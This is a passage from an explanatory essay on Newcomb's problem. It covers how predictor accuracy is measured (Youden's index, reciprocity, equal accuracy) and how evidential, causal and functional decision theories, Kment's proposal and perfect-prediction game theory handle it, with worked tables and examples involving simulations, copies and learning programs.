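Someone who always names the more popular option has an error rate equal to that share, which makes the bound zero. With the usual payoffs, a predictor whose error rate is below 99.9% of this has enough skill for EDT to recommend taking one box, however its errors are distributed. Finley's forecasts show that a predictor can fail this test and still have plenty of skill. He made more errors than he would have by always saying "no tornado", yet his J was well above zero.

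Equal accuracy and reciprocity are useful mainly because they reduce what an analyst has to find out. Three numbers are enough to fix a joint table, for example the base rate b and the predictor's accuracy for each choice. EDT uses only the two accuracies. If they are equal, a single number R replaces them, and the predictor's overall score is also R at any base rate, since bR + (1 − b)R = R. An analyst who assumes equal accuracy can therefore take a predictor's reputation for being "right 90% of the time" and use 0.9 in the calculation.

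Under reciprocity, the analyst can use accuracy by prediction in place of accuracy by choice, but she still needs a figure for each option. Or she can work from the overall accuracy and the base rate, because reciprocity with two options makes the two kinds of error equally common. The table below applies both assumptions to the population in which 100 of 10,000 players take one box, with each predictor right exactly 99% of the time.

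| Predictor | One-boxers recognised | Two-boxers recognised | J | EDT value, one box | EDT value, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "two boxes" | 0 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Meets the reciprocity condition | 50 of 100 | 9,850 of 9,900 | 0.49 | $500,000 | about $6,000 |
| Has equal accuracy | 99 of 100 | 9,801 of 9,900 | 0.98 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

An analyst reasoning evidentially will recommend taking one box here whether they assume reciprocity or equal accuracy, but they will value that choice at $500,000 under reciprocity and $990,000 under equal accuracy.

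### From accuracy by prediction to accuracy by choice

A record may show how often each kind of forecast came true. To get from there to accuracy by choice, one uses Bayes' rule:

P(S1 | A1) = P(A1 | S1) × P(S1) / [P(A1 | S1) × P(S1) + P(A1 | S2) × P(S2)]

The denominator is the base rate of one-boxing, which is the sum of the rates of one-boxers the predictor identified correctly and those it missed. The accuracy of two-box forecasts gives P(A1 | S2), which equals 1 − P(A2 | S2). The extra information required is P(S1), how often the predictor predicts one-boxing.

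Finley published the counts needed for this calculation, which are how many forecasts of each kind he made and how many came true. Only 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts were correct. His 2,703 forecasts of no tornado were wrong 23 times, so 51 tornadoes occurred in all, and he had forecast 55% of them. That is nearly twice the 28% of his tornado forecasts that were correct, because he forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they happened.

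Even when both kinds of forecast are highly accurate, EDT's recommendation can still depend on how often the predictor makes each one. Suppose a predictor forecasts one box for 10 of 100,000 players and is right about 9 of them. It forecasts two boxes for the other 99,990 and is right about 89,991. Forecasts of each kind come true 90% of the time. But 10,008 players took one box, and the predictor forecast this for only 9 of them, so a one-boxer has less than one chance in 1,000 of finding the million. EDT values one box at about $899 and two boxes at about $1,011. If the predictor had made equal numbers of each forecast with the same 90% accuracy, EDT would have favoured one box by $799,000.

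Accuracy by prediction also has an index, the Predictive Summary Index, which *Novel Tools for Single Comparative and Unified Evaluation* credits to Linn and Grunau (2004). It adds the shares of positive and negative results that are correct and subtracts 1. The predictor with only 10 one-box forecasts has a summary index of 0.8 but a J of about 0.0009. The two indices always have the same sign when both exist, so a high summary index shows that the predictor has some skill, but it cannot show that the skill is enough to pass the threshold.

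A record of the players' winnings alone would be enough to construct the whole joint table of choices and forecasts, by counting how many players received each amount. The four possible payouts are all different, so each one corresponds to a single combination of choice and forecast. For example, a player who won $1,000,000 one-boxed and was predicted to, while a player who won $1,001,000 two-boxed but was predicted to one-box.

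Researchers could also start from the choices, find 200 one-boxers and 200 two-boxers, and look up the prediction for each. Silveira and colleagues note that a medical study measuring sensitivity and specificity may recruit healthy and sick people in any proportion, because neither measure depends on how common the disease is. The share of positive results that are correct does depend on it, so researchers can read that share directly from their table only if the sample has the same proportions as the population. With either method, the record must include enough people who took each option. Silveira and colleagues accept a test as diagnostic only if the confidence interval for J, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, lies above zero. A record with only three one-boxers would rarely meet that standard.

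### Neal's reply

Neal answers Levi by assuming equal accuracy, which he considers the natural reading because it describes the predictor's skill whatever the mix of one-boxers and two-boxers. Medical testing supports his choice of measure. Silveira and colleagues describe an HIV test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%. In a general population where 0.24% of people have the virus, only about 14% of positive results are correct. Among people who inject drugs in Brazil, 23.1% of whom have the virus, about 95% of positive results are correct. Sensitivity and specificity show that the test is equally good at telling infected people from uninfected ones in both settings, just as accuracy by choice describes a predictor's skill whatever the mix of choices.

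But this is a reason to measure accuracy separately for each choice, and it does not require the two accuracies to be equal. A predictor who recognises 80% of one-boxers and every two-boxer has a J of 0.8 whatever the base rate. Neal acknowledges that a predictor may have to randomise to reach the same accuracy for both groups. This one could do so by changing one in six of its two-box forecasts to "one box" at random. It would then be right about 83% of each group, but its J would fall to 0.67. Making the accuracies equal can therefore reduce the skill that the assumption is supposed to describe. The assumption is harmless as a simplification, since EDT's verdict depends only on J.

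Levi's argument still holds as a point about inference. Neal specifies a problem in which EDT and CDT clearly conflict, which is what decision theorists want from the example, but his specification doesn't follow from the statement that the predictor is usually right. An agent who has a real track record still has to find out how accurate the predictor was for each group. In practice, these separate accuracies will seldom change EDT's verdict if the predictor has any real skill, because J only has to reach 0.001. But they can greatly change the amount at stake, and reciprocity remains unproved.

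Accuracy by choice can also vary with the kinds of people who make each choice, which Neal's reply leaves out, though it does not vary with the proportion of one-boxers as such. Suppose there are 1,000 players. Of the 500 who are philosophy students, 450 take two boxes, and of the other 500, 450 take one. A predictor that says "two boxes" for every student and "one box" for everyone else is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and it makes 500 forecasts of each kind. It satisfies both equal accuracy and reciprocity, with a J of 0.8. If the next 1,000 players are all students who choose as the earlier students did, the predictor will say "two boxes" every time. It will still be right about 90% of players, but J will be zero.

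## Does symmetric dependence mean that each influences the other?

Symmetric statistical dependence does not mean that prediction and choice influence each other. A good record can show how strongly they depend on each other, but not why. In Newcomb's problem, neither influences the other, because the agent never learns the prediction and can't change it by the time she chooses. Decision theorists disagree about whether she may still reason that the prediction would have been different if she had chosen differently.

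### Who sets which probabilities

Wolpert and Benford trace the dispute to who sets each factor when the joint table is written as P(S | A) × P(A) or as P(A | S) × P(S). In the one-boxer's picture, the predictor sets two of the table's three numbers, its accuracy for each choice, and the agent sets the third. In the two-boxer's picture, each party sets one number, and the third is fixed by the assumption that the agent's choice does not depend on the forecast.

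Their proof that the pictures conflict uses only a little algebra. Suppose the predictor has the same accuracy α > 1/2 for both choices, and the agent takes one box with probability z.

| | Predictor said one box | Predictor said two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | αz | (1 − α)z |
| She takes two boxes | (1 − α)(1 − z) | α(1 − z) |

If her choice ignores the forecast, the odds that she takes one box must be the same in both columns:

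αz / [(1 − α)(1 − z)] = (1 − α)z / [α(1 − z)]

Suppose z lies strictly between 0 and 1. Cancelling z and 1 − z and cross-multiplying gives α² = (1 − α)², which is true only if α is one half. (If α is 1, the left-hand side is undefined, but each forecast then determines the choice, so the odds differ.) If the accuracy is above one half, z must therefore be 0 or 1, so the agent always makes the same choice. With α at 0.9 and z at one half, for example, the odds of one-boxing are 9 to 1 after a forecast of one box and 1 to 9 after a forecast of two.

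The proof does not depend on equal accuracy or on accuracy above one half. If some people choose each option and Youden's index, J, is not zero, choice and forecast are dependent, which rules out the two-boxer's picture as Wolpert and Benford describe it.

They also checked whether some mixture of the two games could capture what Newcomb meant. One mixture gives each party the powers it has in both games. But if the predictor chooses to be right every time, the agent's choice of probability determines how often the predictor says "one box", which the predictor was also free to set. Another mixture gives the agent her power from the two-boxer's game and the predictor its power from the one-boxer's game. This requires a choice that ignores the forecast and a forecast that tracks the choice, and the proof shows that no joint table has both features. The reverse mixture is consistent, but it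 is the same as the two-boxer's game. That leaves the two original games, each of which, they argue, has a single correct answer.

The same conflict follows directly from the symmetry of statistical dependence. Nobody can consistently hold that the forecast is a good guide to the choice and that the choice is statistically independent of the forecast. This argument is sound, but it counts against two-boxers only if they must accept that statistical independence. The usual reason given for thinking they must is that they regard prediction and choice as causally independent.

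### Causal independence is not statistical independence

Neal rejects that step, and he quotes Lewis to show that causal decision theory (CDT) does not need it. Lewis defined the value of an act using the agent's probabilities for "dependency hypotheses", which are full accounts of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers two such hypotheses, that the opaque box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. Lewis insisted on using her unconditional probabilities for these hypotheses, not her probabilities given the act. This instruction would be pointless if the conditional and unconditional probabilities were always equal.

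Both calculations can therefore start from the same joint table. If the earlier predictor predicts 90% of each group correctly and half of all players take one box, the unconditional probability that the box is full is 0.5. CDT uses this probability for both acts.

| | Probability of a full box, for one-boxing | Probability of a full box, for two-boxing | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
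| EDT | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| CDT | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The CDT row does not assume that prediction and choice are statistically independent. Fully specifying the game does not remove the conflict between evidential decision theory (EDT) and CDT, which still give opposite advice.

Wolpert and Benford note that their analysis does not depend on whether the forecast comes first, so it still holds if the predictor simply watches the choice. The one-boxer then worries that the predictor can see her choice, rather than foresee it, and the two-boxer believes he can hide his choice completely. They think this makes the difference between the two much starker. But if the predictor fills the box only after watching, taking one box causes the million to be there, and CDT recommends taking one box. The joint table could be the same as when the forecast comes first, where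 CDT recommends taking both. Because the analysis does not distinguish these versions, it leaves out what causal decision theorists care about.

### If she had chosen otherwise

One event depends counterfactually on another if it would have been different had the other been different. Effects usually depend on their causes in this way. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, by the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny with Stéphane Reiche and Jean-Pierre Dupuy, argues that counterfactual dependence can also occur without causation, and that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice. A two-boxer who gets $1,000 thinks that the prediction was right but could have been wrong, and that she would have got nothing if she had taken one box. A one-boxer who gets $1 million thinks that if she had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen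 that too, leaving her with $1,000. On this account both are rational, since each maximises her winnings given her assumptions.

Some philosophers had already described dependence of this kind. Leslie (1991) imagines a double in the other half of the universe who does whatever he does. When Leslie throws a stone, the double throws one too, with his own hand. Leslie holds that he can still make the double's throw certain by choosing to throw. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) argues that the puzzle supports a similar claim in theology, that what God knows in advance depends counterfactually on what people will freely do.

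Fourny and his co-authors go further and say that counterfactual dependence is technically just statistical dependence, so it is symmetric and ignores the direction of time. But two things can be statistically dependent without being counterfactually dependent. On the plane described earlier, wealth and cabin class are statistically dependent, but an upgrade would not have made anyone richer. Frequencies describe how differences between people tend to go together, which doesn't establish what would have happened to one person if she had acted differently. Saying that the prediction would have matched the other choice therefore adds an assumption to the joint table, even if the predictor is ideal.

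### A game between players who foresee each other

The assumption has consequences beyond Newcomb's problem. In standard game theory, each player takes the others' strategies as given when she looks for her best reply. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, a player treats even earlier moves as responses to her own, because she assumes that earlier players foresaw what she would do. The paper compares this to an industry in which one firm commits first and expects its rival to react, except that here the reaction has already happened.

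One of its examples is a game of trust. Peter moves first. He can decline to deal with Mary, which ends the game, or he can trust her. If he trusts her, she can honour the deal or cheat.

| Outcome | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter declines | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts, Mary honours the deal | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts, Mary cheats | −1 | 2 |

The usual method, backward induction, starts with the last move. Mary prefers 2 to 1, so she cheats if she gets to choose. Peter works this out and declines, and both end up with nothing, although both would prefer a deal that Mary honoured.

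In the alternative method, the players consider only outcomes that could still happen if both of them foresaw them. Suppose they both know that Peter will trust and Mary will cheat. Peter would then decline, since 0 is better than −1, and the predicted outcome would not occur. No correct prediction can include that outcome, so the players rule it out. This is the method's first principle. The second is that a player takes a branch if every outcome left on it is better for him than every outcome left elsewhere. Trusting now gives Peter 1 and declining gives him 0, so he trusts. The only outcome left for Mary is the one in which she honours the deal, so she does.

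Oddly, the argument uses Peter's refusal to rule out cheating, even though he never refuses. Fourny and his co-authors answer that the refusal follows only from supposing that Mary cheats. That supposition leads to a contradiction, so it is false, and its consequences need not be true.

They prove that a finite game of this type has exactly one such equilibrium if it involves no chance, players can see all earlier moves, and no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. They also prove that no other outcome is better for both players. In another of their games, a referee adds a dollar at a time to a pot while two players take turns choosing whether to claim it or leave it. Under backward induction, the first player claims the pot at once, whereas players who assume perfect prediction leave it until the end.

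Mary's decision relies most heavily on the counterfactual assumption. When her turn comes, Peter has already trusted her, and she knows it. A causal decision theorist would point out that cheating now brings her 2 instead of 1. Mary declines because, if she were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and she would never have had this turn. To reason this way, she has to consider a past in which Peter did not trust her, which she knows did not happen. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent does not know what is in the box. The paper accepts this consequence and describes Mary as forbidding herself a move that her own reasoning has shown to be illogical.

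The proofs show that players who share the assumption will predict each other correctly, which is a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, but they don't show that the assumption is true of anyone. If Peter relies on it and Mary doesn't, she cheats and he loses 1.

### Holding the past fixed

Causal decision theorists usually evaluate such counterfactuals differently. Kment describes their method in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* before proposing an alternative. To judge what would happen if the agent did something, they consider the possible situations in which she does it that are most like the actual one. On Lewis's account, these situations match the actual past until the act or shortly before it, then diverge just enough for the act to take place. If the laws and yesterday's circumstances had already determined that she would do something else, the divergence requires a small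 violation of the laws, which Lewis called a miracle.

On this account, a one-boxer who finds the million would also have found it if she had taken both boxes. The forecast is in the past, so it would have been the same, and even a predictor who has never made a mistake would have made one. Counterfactual dependence is then asymmetric, because a different forecast would have changed the contents of the box, while a different choice would have left the forecast as it was.

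The account fits everyday reasoning well. Someone who narrowly missed a train thinks that she would have caught it if she had left earlier, and assumes that the timetable would have been the same. But one-boxers doubt that this is the right rule for choosing counterfactuals when part of the past is a forecast of the act in question.

### One function behind both

*Functional Decision Theory* offers a reason to treat forecasts differently from other past events. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but someone who sees one answer can infer the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two outputs "subjunctively depend" on the function that both calculators compute. Likewise, the agent's choice and an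 accurate forecast of it both depend on the function by which she decides. They say they could also have described the two as depending on each other, and that positing a common function only makes the theory easier to explain.

A follower of the theory asks what would happen if her decision function gave a different output, changing everything that depends on that output and holding the rest fixed. In Newcomb's problem the forecast changes with the choice, so she takes one box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she compares a 99% chance of a full box with a 99% chance of an empty one, as a follower of EDT would.

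But the theory differs from EDT when a correlation has another source. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. Under EDT, at least in its simple form, the agent should not smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she should smoke. The lesion involves no prediction of her decision, so imagining a different decision gives her no reason to imagine a different state of health. The theory would treat a lesion and a predictor differently even if they produced exactly the same joint table.

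Functional decision theory also differs from EDT when the agent knows more. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put the million in the second box only if it expected her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Once she sees that both are full, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking everything. Functional decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000, because agents who decide that way usually find the million. This advice resembles Mary's decision to honour the deal after Peter has trusted her.

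The main difficulty is that the agent has to ask what would happen if her decision function gave a different output, when a mathematical function's output is necessary. This is like asking what would happen if 6288 and 1048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory theory of such reasoning, and they call this their theory's main drawback compared with CDT. Asking what would happen if she used another function does not help. She would also have to imagine every predictor of her actual function forecasting as if that function behaved like the other one, which raises the same problem.

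They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. The comparison is reasonable while the agent is deliberating and does not yet know what her function will output. It is weaker once she knows the output, because a mathematician who has refuted a conjecture no longer treats it as a possibility. The theory also needs a principled way to tell which systems model the agent well enough for the forecast to depend on her function. The example of the calculators, where the answer is obvious, does not provide one.

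### Kment's intermediate proposal

Kment agrees with causal decision theorists that an agent should hold fixed whatever her decision does not causally affect, but thinks they don't do so consistently. Kment's evidence is a bet, devised by Ahmed, in which an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. She chooses whether to raise her arm, and her winnings depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws determined that she would not raise it.

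| | Determined not to raise it | Not determined not to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| She does not raise it | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If p is the probability that the past determined her not to raise her arm, CDT with the past held fixed values raising it at 11p − 1 dollars and not raising it at 11p − 10, so raising it is better by $9 whatever p is. Yet she is certain to lose $1 if she raises it and to win $1 if she doesn't, because her act shows which column she is in. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that she should keep her arm down. The past is in effect an infallible predictor here, and the cells that make raising her arm look attractive describe combinations she knows are impossible.

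Kment's diagnosis is that the usual rule does not hold enough fixed. It keeps yesterday's events the same but allows a small miracle, and so gives up the laws, which her decision does not affect either. He proposes that she evaluate each option on the assumption that the facts beyond her influence leave it possible. What follows is a mixture of the two theories:

Value of an option = w × (its EDT value if those facts determine her act) + (1 − w) × (its CDT value if they do not)

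Here w is her probability that facts beyond her influence determine her act, given that those facts leave this option possible. An agent should follow EDT if she is certain that such facts determine her act, and CDT if she is certain that they don't.

In Newcomb's problem, the mixture favours one-boxing much more often than it might seem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate for each choice and the agent thinks she is equally likely to take either option, whether or not facts beyond her influence determine her act. Suppose also that she gives only a 10% probability to such facts determining it. In half of that 10%, one-boxing is impossible. Given that one-boxing is possible, the probability that her act is determined is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, and the same holds for two-boxing. One-boxing then has an expected value of about $525,800, and two-boxing about $475,200. She should take both boxes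 only if she is at least 99.8% sure that facts beyond her influence do not determine her choice. The proposal lies between the two theories in form, but it would lead most people who seriously doubt that their choice is undetermined to take one box.

Kment reports a causal reply to Ahmed's bet from Joyce, who discusses a version in which the agent is highly confident, but not certain, that a deterministic law holds. Joyce argues that if the law holds, the agent is not really facing a choice, so she should compare her options on the assumption that it doesn't, and therefore raise her arm. Kment answers with another bet. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone nearly certain of determinism should ignore the possibility that it is true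 and bet against it to win $1. That seems wrong, which is a good reason to keep the determined cases in the calculation.

### Does certainty rule out a wrong prediction?

An infallible predictor seems to make this discussion unnecessary. Removing the two cells of the payoff table in which the prediction is wrong leaves the agent with $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. The argument for taking both boxes depends on the removed cells, because it compares getting $1,000,000 with getting $1,001,000.

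Whether she may strike them out depends on what "infallible" means. It could mean that the predictor is never in fact wrong, or that it would have been right whatever the agent had done. The first does not imply the second. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin for each of 1,000 players, and someone keeps only the records of the 500 or so games in which it happened to be right. Every forecast in those records is correct, so both kinds of accuracy are 1. But in each of those games the prediction would have been wrong if the player had chosen differently. A zero in the joint table therefore does not show what would have happened if the agent had taken the other option. Jordan Howard Sobel, who wrote *Infallible predictors* (1988) and defended taking both boxes in the standard problem, later pointed out that Nozick had never addressed how the two kinds of predictor are related.

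In Nozick's original problem the prediction is "almost certainly" correct, but he also considered the case where it is certain. He found it hard to see why certainty should change a two-boxer's mind, since the minute chance of error was never her reason for taking both boxes. EDT and CDT both support his doubt. With a predictor who is right 99.99% of the time, EDT values one box at $999,900 and two boxes at $1,100. At 100% the values are almost the same, $1,000,000 and $1,000. CDT with the past held fixed values two boxes $1,000 above one box at any level of accuracy. Only someone who follows CDT below 100% and EDT at 100% finds a sudden difference.

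Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) argues that it makes no difference whether the predictor is certain to be correct, and that many people think it does because of a well-documented cognitive illusion. If he is right, anyone who would take one box when the predictor is infallible must either do the same when it is nearly infallible or give up the first verdict, and consistency alone doesn't settle which.

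Kment also defends a sudden change, but at a different point, which depends on whether the agent is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, or at least guarantee that the forecast matches it. If she is certain of this, she should take one box, because the forecast is correct in every possible situation that preserves those facts. If she is certain that those facts leave both options possible, she should take both boxes, however reliable the predictor is. So even when the predictor is right 99% of the time, she should take one box if she is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice.

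This reintroduces the kind of jump that worried Nozick. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that the past gives one of her options a 99.99% chance without determining it, Kment's theory values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past fully determines her choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that her evidence changes just as abruptly. Learning that one-boxing is possible gives her no evidence about the box while both options are possible, but if only one option is possible, learning that it is one-boxing lets her infer that she will take one box and that the box is therefore almost certainly full.

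The reply explains where the jump comes from, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the agent should not evaluate her options on that assumption. The jump also matters less for an agent who is unsure whether her choice is determined, since Kment's formula changes smoothly as her confidence grows. On his view, she needs to know how the predictor manages to be right, and she cannot learn that from a flawless record.

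## What arrangement would make prediction and choice depend on each other symmetrically?

Prediction and choice are guaranteed to depend on each other symmetrically, for any mix of players, when the predictor draws its forecast at random from the same probabilities that govern the agent's choice. A single run of a faithful simulation does this. Several other arrangements predict better but do not guarantee the symmetry. To know whether it holds, an agent has to look at what produces the prediction and the choice.

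Causal diagrams make the arrangements easier to compare. An arrow from one event to another means that the first directly influences the second.

### A trait behind both

In the simplest arrangement, the predictor observes a trait, such as a gene, that influences the choice. The diagram has arrows from the trait to both the prediction and the choice, but no arrow between those two, so the trait is their common cause. Neal discusses a story of this kind by the philosopher John Pollock, in which people carry either a "one box" or a "two box" variant of a gene.

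If nothing else connects prediction and choice, the trait screens them off from each other. Among people with the same variant, the predictor is no more likely to have predicted "one box" for those who take one box than for those who take two. All the dependence in the joint table then comes from differences between the carriers of the two variants.

The resolution that causal decision theory (CDT) recommends depends on when the predictor examines the agent. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, if the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, even a resolution she makes years before the game comes too late to affect the forecast. CDT therefore recommends resolving to take both boxes. If the predictor examines her just before the game, an earlier resolution could influence what it finds, and CDT would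 recommend resolving to take only one.

The diagram does not determine whether reciprocity holds, because it leaves out how the predictor turns what it sees into a forecast.

### Two draws from one disposition

Call an agent's probabilities of taking each option her disposition, and write p(a) for her probability of taking option a. Suppose the predictor knows her disposition and draws its forecast from it, independently of the draw that produces her choice. The probability that she takes option a and the predictor says b is then p(a) × p(b). For the whole population, this has to be averaged over everyone's dispositions:

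P(A=a and S=b) = average of p(a) × p(b) = average of p(b) × p(a) = P(A=b and S=a)

The joint table is therefore symmetric about its diagonal for any number of options and any mix of dispositions, so reciprocity holds for every option that people sometimes take.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 players each take one box with probability 0.9, and the other 200 do so with probability 0.3. The expected numbers are:

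| Players | A1 and S1 | A1 and S2 | A2 and S1 | A2 and S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with probability 0.9 | 648 | 72 | 72 | 8 |
| 200 with probability 0.3 | 18 | 42 | 42 | 98 |
| All 1,000 | 666 | 114 | 114 | 106 |

Players take one box 780 times, and the predictor predicts one-boxing 780 times. It correctly predicts 666 of the 780 one-box choices (0.854), so the same share of its one-box predictions are correct. For two-boxing, both rates are only 106/220 (0.482). The predictor does badly with two-boxers because 80 of the 220 come from the group that usually takes one box, and it predicts one-boxing for 72 of those 80.

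Symmetry does not guarantee skill here either. With two options, Youden's index works out as:

J = (variance of p(1) across players) / (b × (1 − b))

The variance measures how widely the players' probabilities of one-boxing differ, and b is the base rate of one-boxing. In the example, J is 0.0576/0.1716, or about 0.34. J would be zero if everyone had the same disposition, because a draw from that disposition would give no information about who chooses what. It reaches 1 only if each player is either certain to one-box or certain to two-box.

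A predictor with the same information could instead predict each player's likelier act. It would predict one-boxing for all 800 players in the larger group and two-boxing for the other 200, and it would be right 720 + 140 = 860 times, compared with 772 for the predictor that draws. But it would predict one-boxing 800 times, while only 780 players would one-box. It would be right about 720/780, or 0.923, of the players who one-box, while 720/800, or 0.9, of its one-boxing predictions would be right. For two-boxing, the corresponding figures are 0.636 and 0.7. Because the two figures differ for each act, reciprocity fails, even though the causal diagram is the same.

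### Running the agent in advance

A predictor that can simulate the agent can predict her choice without knowing her disposition. It records her state, including whatever in her brain or program matters to the decision, and runs a model of her deliberation. In the diagram, her earlier state influences both the simulated deliberation, which produces the prediction, and the real one, which produces the choice. Her earlier state is still a common cause, but now the same kind of process leads from it to both the prediction and the choice. If chance events affect the two runs independently and with the same probabilities, a single simulation gives one draw from her disposition, and reciprocity follows.

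Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study this arrangement for programs that learn from rewards. The probability that the opaque box is full equals the probability that the program takes only that box. They consider this more realistic for programs than a predictor of fixed accuracy, because a program can randomise its acts while its source code still reveals the odds. The opaque box holds 10 units or nothing, and the other box holds 5. On any given play, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the opaque one. But a program that takes only the opaque box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so it does best by always taking only that box.

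A common type of learning program estimates the value of each act and comes to favour the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps trying both options and its behaviour settles, it must settle on two-boxing, which earns 5 instead of 10. The program compares acts while its disposition stays roughly fixed, much as CDT compares them while holding the contents of the box fixed.

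Running the simulation more than once makes the predictor more accurate but breaks the symmetry. Suppose the predictor simulates each of the 1,000 players three times and predicts the majority choice. It then predicts one-boxing with probability 0.972 for a player who takes one box with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.216 for a player who takes one box with probability 0.3.

| Predictor | Share of forecasts correct | One box, by choice | One box, by prediction | Two boxes, by choice | Two boxes, by prediction |
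|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.772 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.482 | 0.482 |
| Majority of three runs | 0.825 | 0.914 | 0.868 | 0.509 | 0.625 |
| Names the likelier act | 0.860 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 0.636 | 0.700 |

As the number of runs grows, the majority almost always matches the player's likelier act, so the figures approach those in the last row.

Noise from outside the agent can also break the symmetry. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75% accuracy for each choice as one that tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent, and on heads it fills the box or leaves it empty with even odds. The imperfect predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also mixes draws from the program's policy with even-odds guesses. Suppose everyone has a settled choice and 10% of players take one box. The coin-tossing predictor then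 predicts one-boxing for 30% of players, and only a quarter of those predictions are correct. If it guessed "one box" 10% of the time on heads, the share of players predicted to one-box would again match the share who do. It would then correctly predict 55% of one-boxers, and 55% of its one-box predictions would be correct.

### An exact copy

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so a predictor can be infallible by running a copy of it on the same inputs. In the diagram, the program and its inputs influence both the copy's output and the original's. The two outputs always match, so the joint table is empty off its diagonal.

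*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes code for a test environment that works this way. The environment stores a copy of the learning program and runs it to compute what the original would do if all its rewards so far had been zero. This assumes that the copy has had the same training as the original. When Newcomb's problem is set up with such an environment, the best strategy is to take one box.

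If a program uses random numbers to choose, its copy can predict it perfectly only by using the same numbers. If each draws its own numbers, the two choose independently with the same probabilities. A program that takes one box with probability 0.9 then agrees with its copy only 82% of the time, but prediction and choice still depend on each other symmetrically.

The predictor also has to keep its forecast from the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a predictor may not be able to stay accurate if it shares its forecast. Receiving the forecast gives the original an input that the copy lacked, and a program designed to do the opposite of any forecast it receives would make that forecast false.

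Neal doubts that anyone could copy a person so exactly. Quantum physics prevents anyone from duplicating a person's complete physical state without disturbing it. A very good simulation might still be possible if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does.

Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, avoids the difficulty by setting his story in a classical, deterministic universe. Creatures far smaller than any particle known to humans measure the particles in the player's body accurately enough to compute her behaviour up to 24 hours ahead. Almost a day before she decides, they write either £1,000,000 or £0 on a cheque too small for any human instrument to detect. Reciprocity holds because their forecasts are never wrong.

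Schmidt argues that the player would naturally come to think of her choice as influencing what the creatures had written. He calls this backward causation, but grants that other senses of "causation" do not fit the case. Neal sees no backward causation in the ordinary sense. He seems to be right, because the earlier positions of the particles are a common cause that determines both the cheque and the choice.

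### Foreknowledge and backward causation

If a predictor could see the future choice itself, the choice would cause the earlier prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* defines such cases as those where the effect comes before its cause in time but not in causal order, and distinguishes them from time travel, which involves a causal loop. As Price and Liu (2018) explain in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, CDT would then agree with evidential decision theory (EDT) on taking one box, because declining the $1,000 would cause the million to have been there.

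Price and Liu take their title from an example by the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope does not contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem, since staying silent saves tuppence whatever is in the envelope.

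Price and Liu use the case to challenge causal decision theorists who deny that the "Click!" has any influence. If they deny it because causes never come after their effects, they have to explain why that rule should guide action when ignoring it keeps the bills away. If they say instead that a cause is whatever it is rational to use as a means, they cannot apply causal decision theory until they know what is rational. The objection is strongest when no common cause could explain the pattern. When a gene or a simulation explains it, causal decision theorists have a reason to deny backward influence besides the order of events.

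Backward causation does not ensure reciprocity. Suppose the man opens 100 envelopes after saying "Click!" and finds no bills, then opens 100 in silence and finds 60. Every envelope he opened after a "Click!" lacked a bill, but only 100 of the 140 envelopes without bills, or 71%, were opened after a "Click!". A clairvoyant who sees every choice correctly satisfies reciprocity because she is infallible, but one with blurred vision might not.

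### When a change of theory changes the prediction

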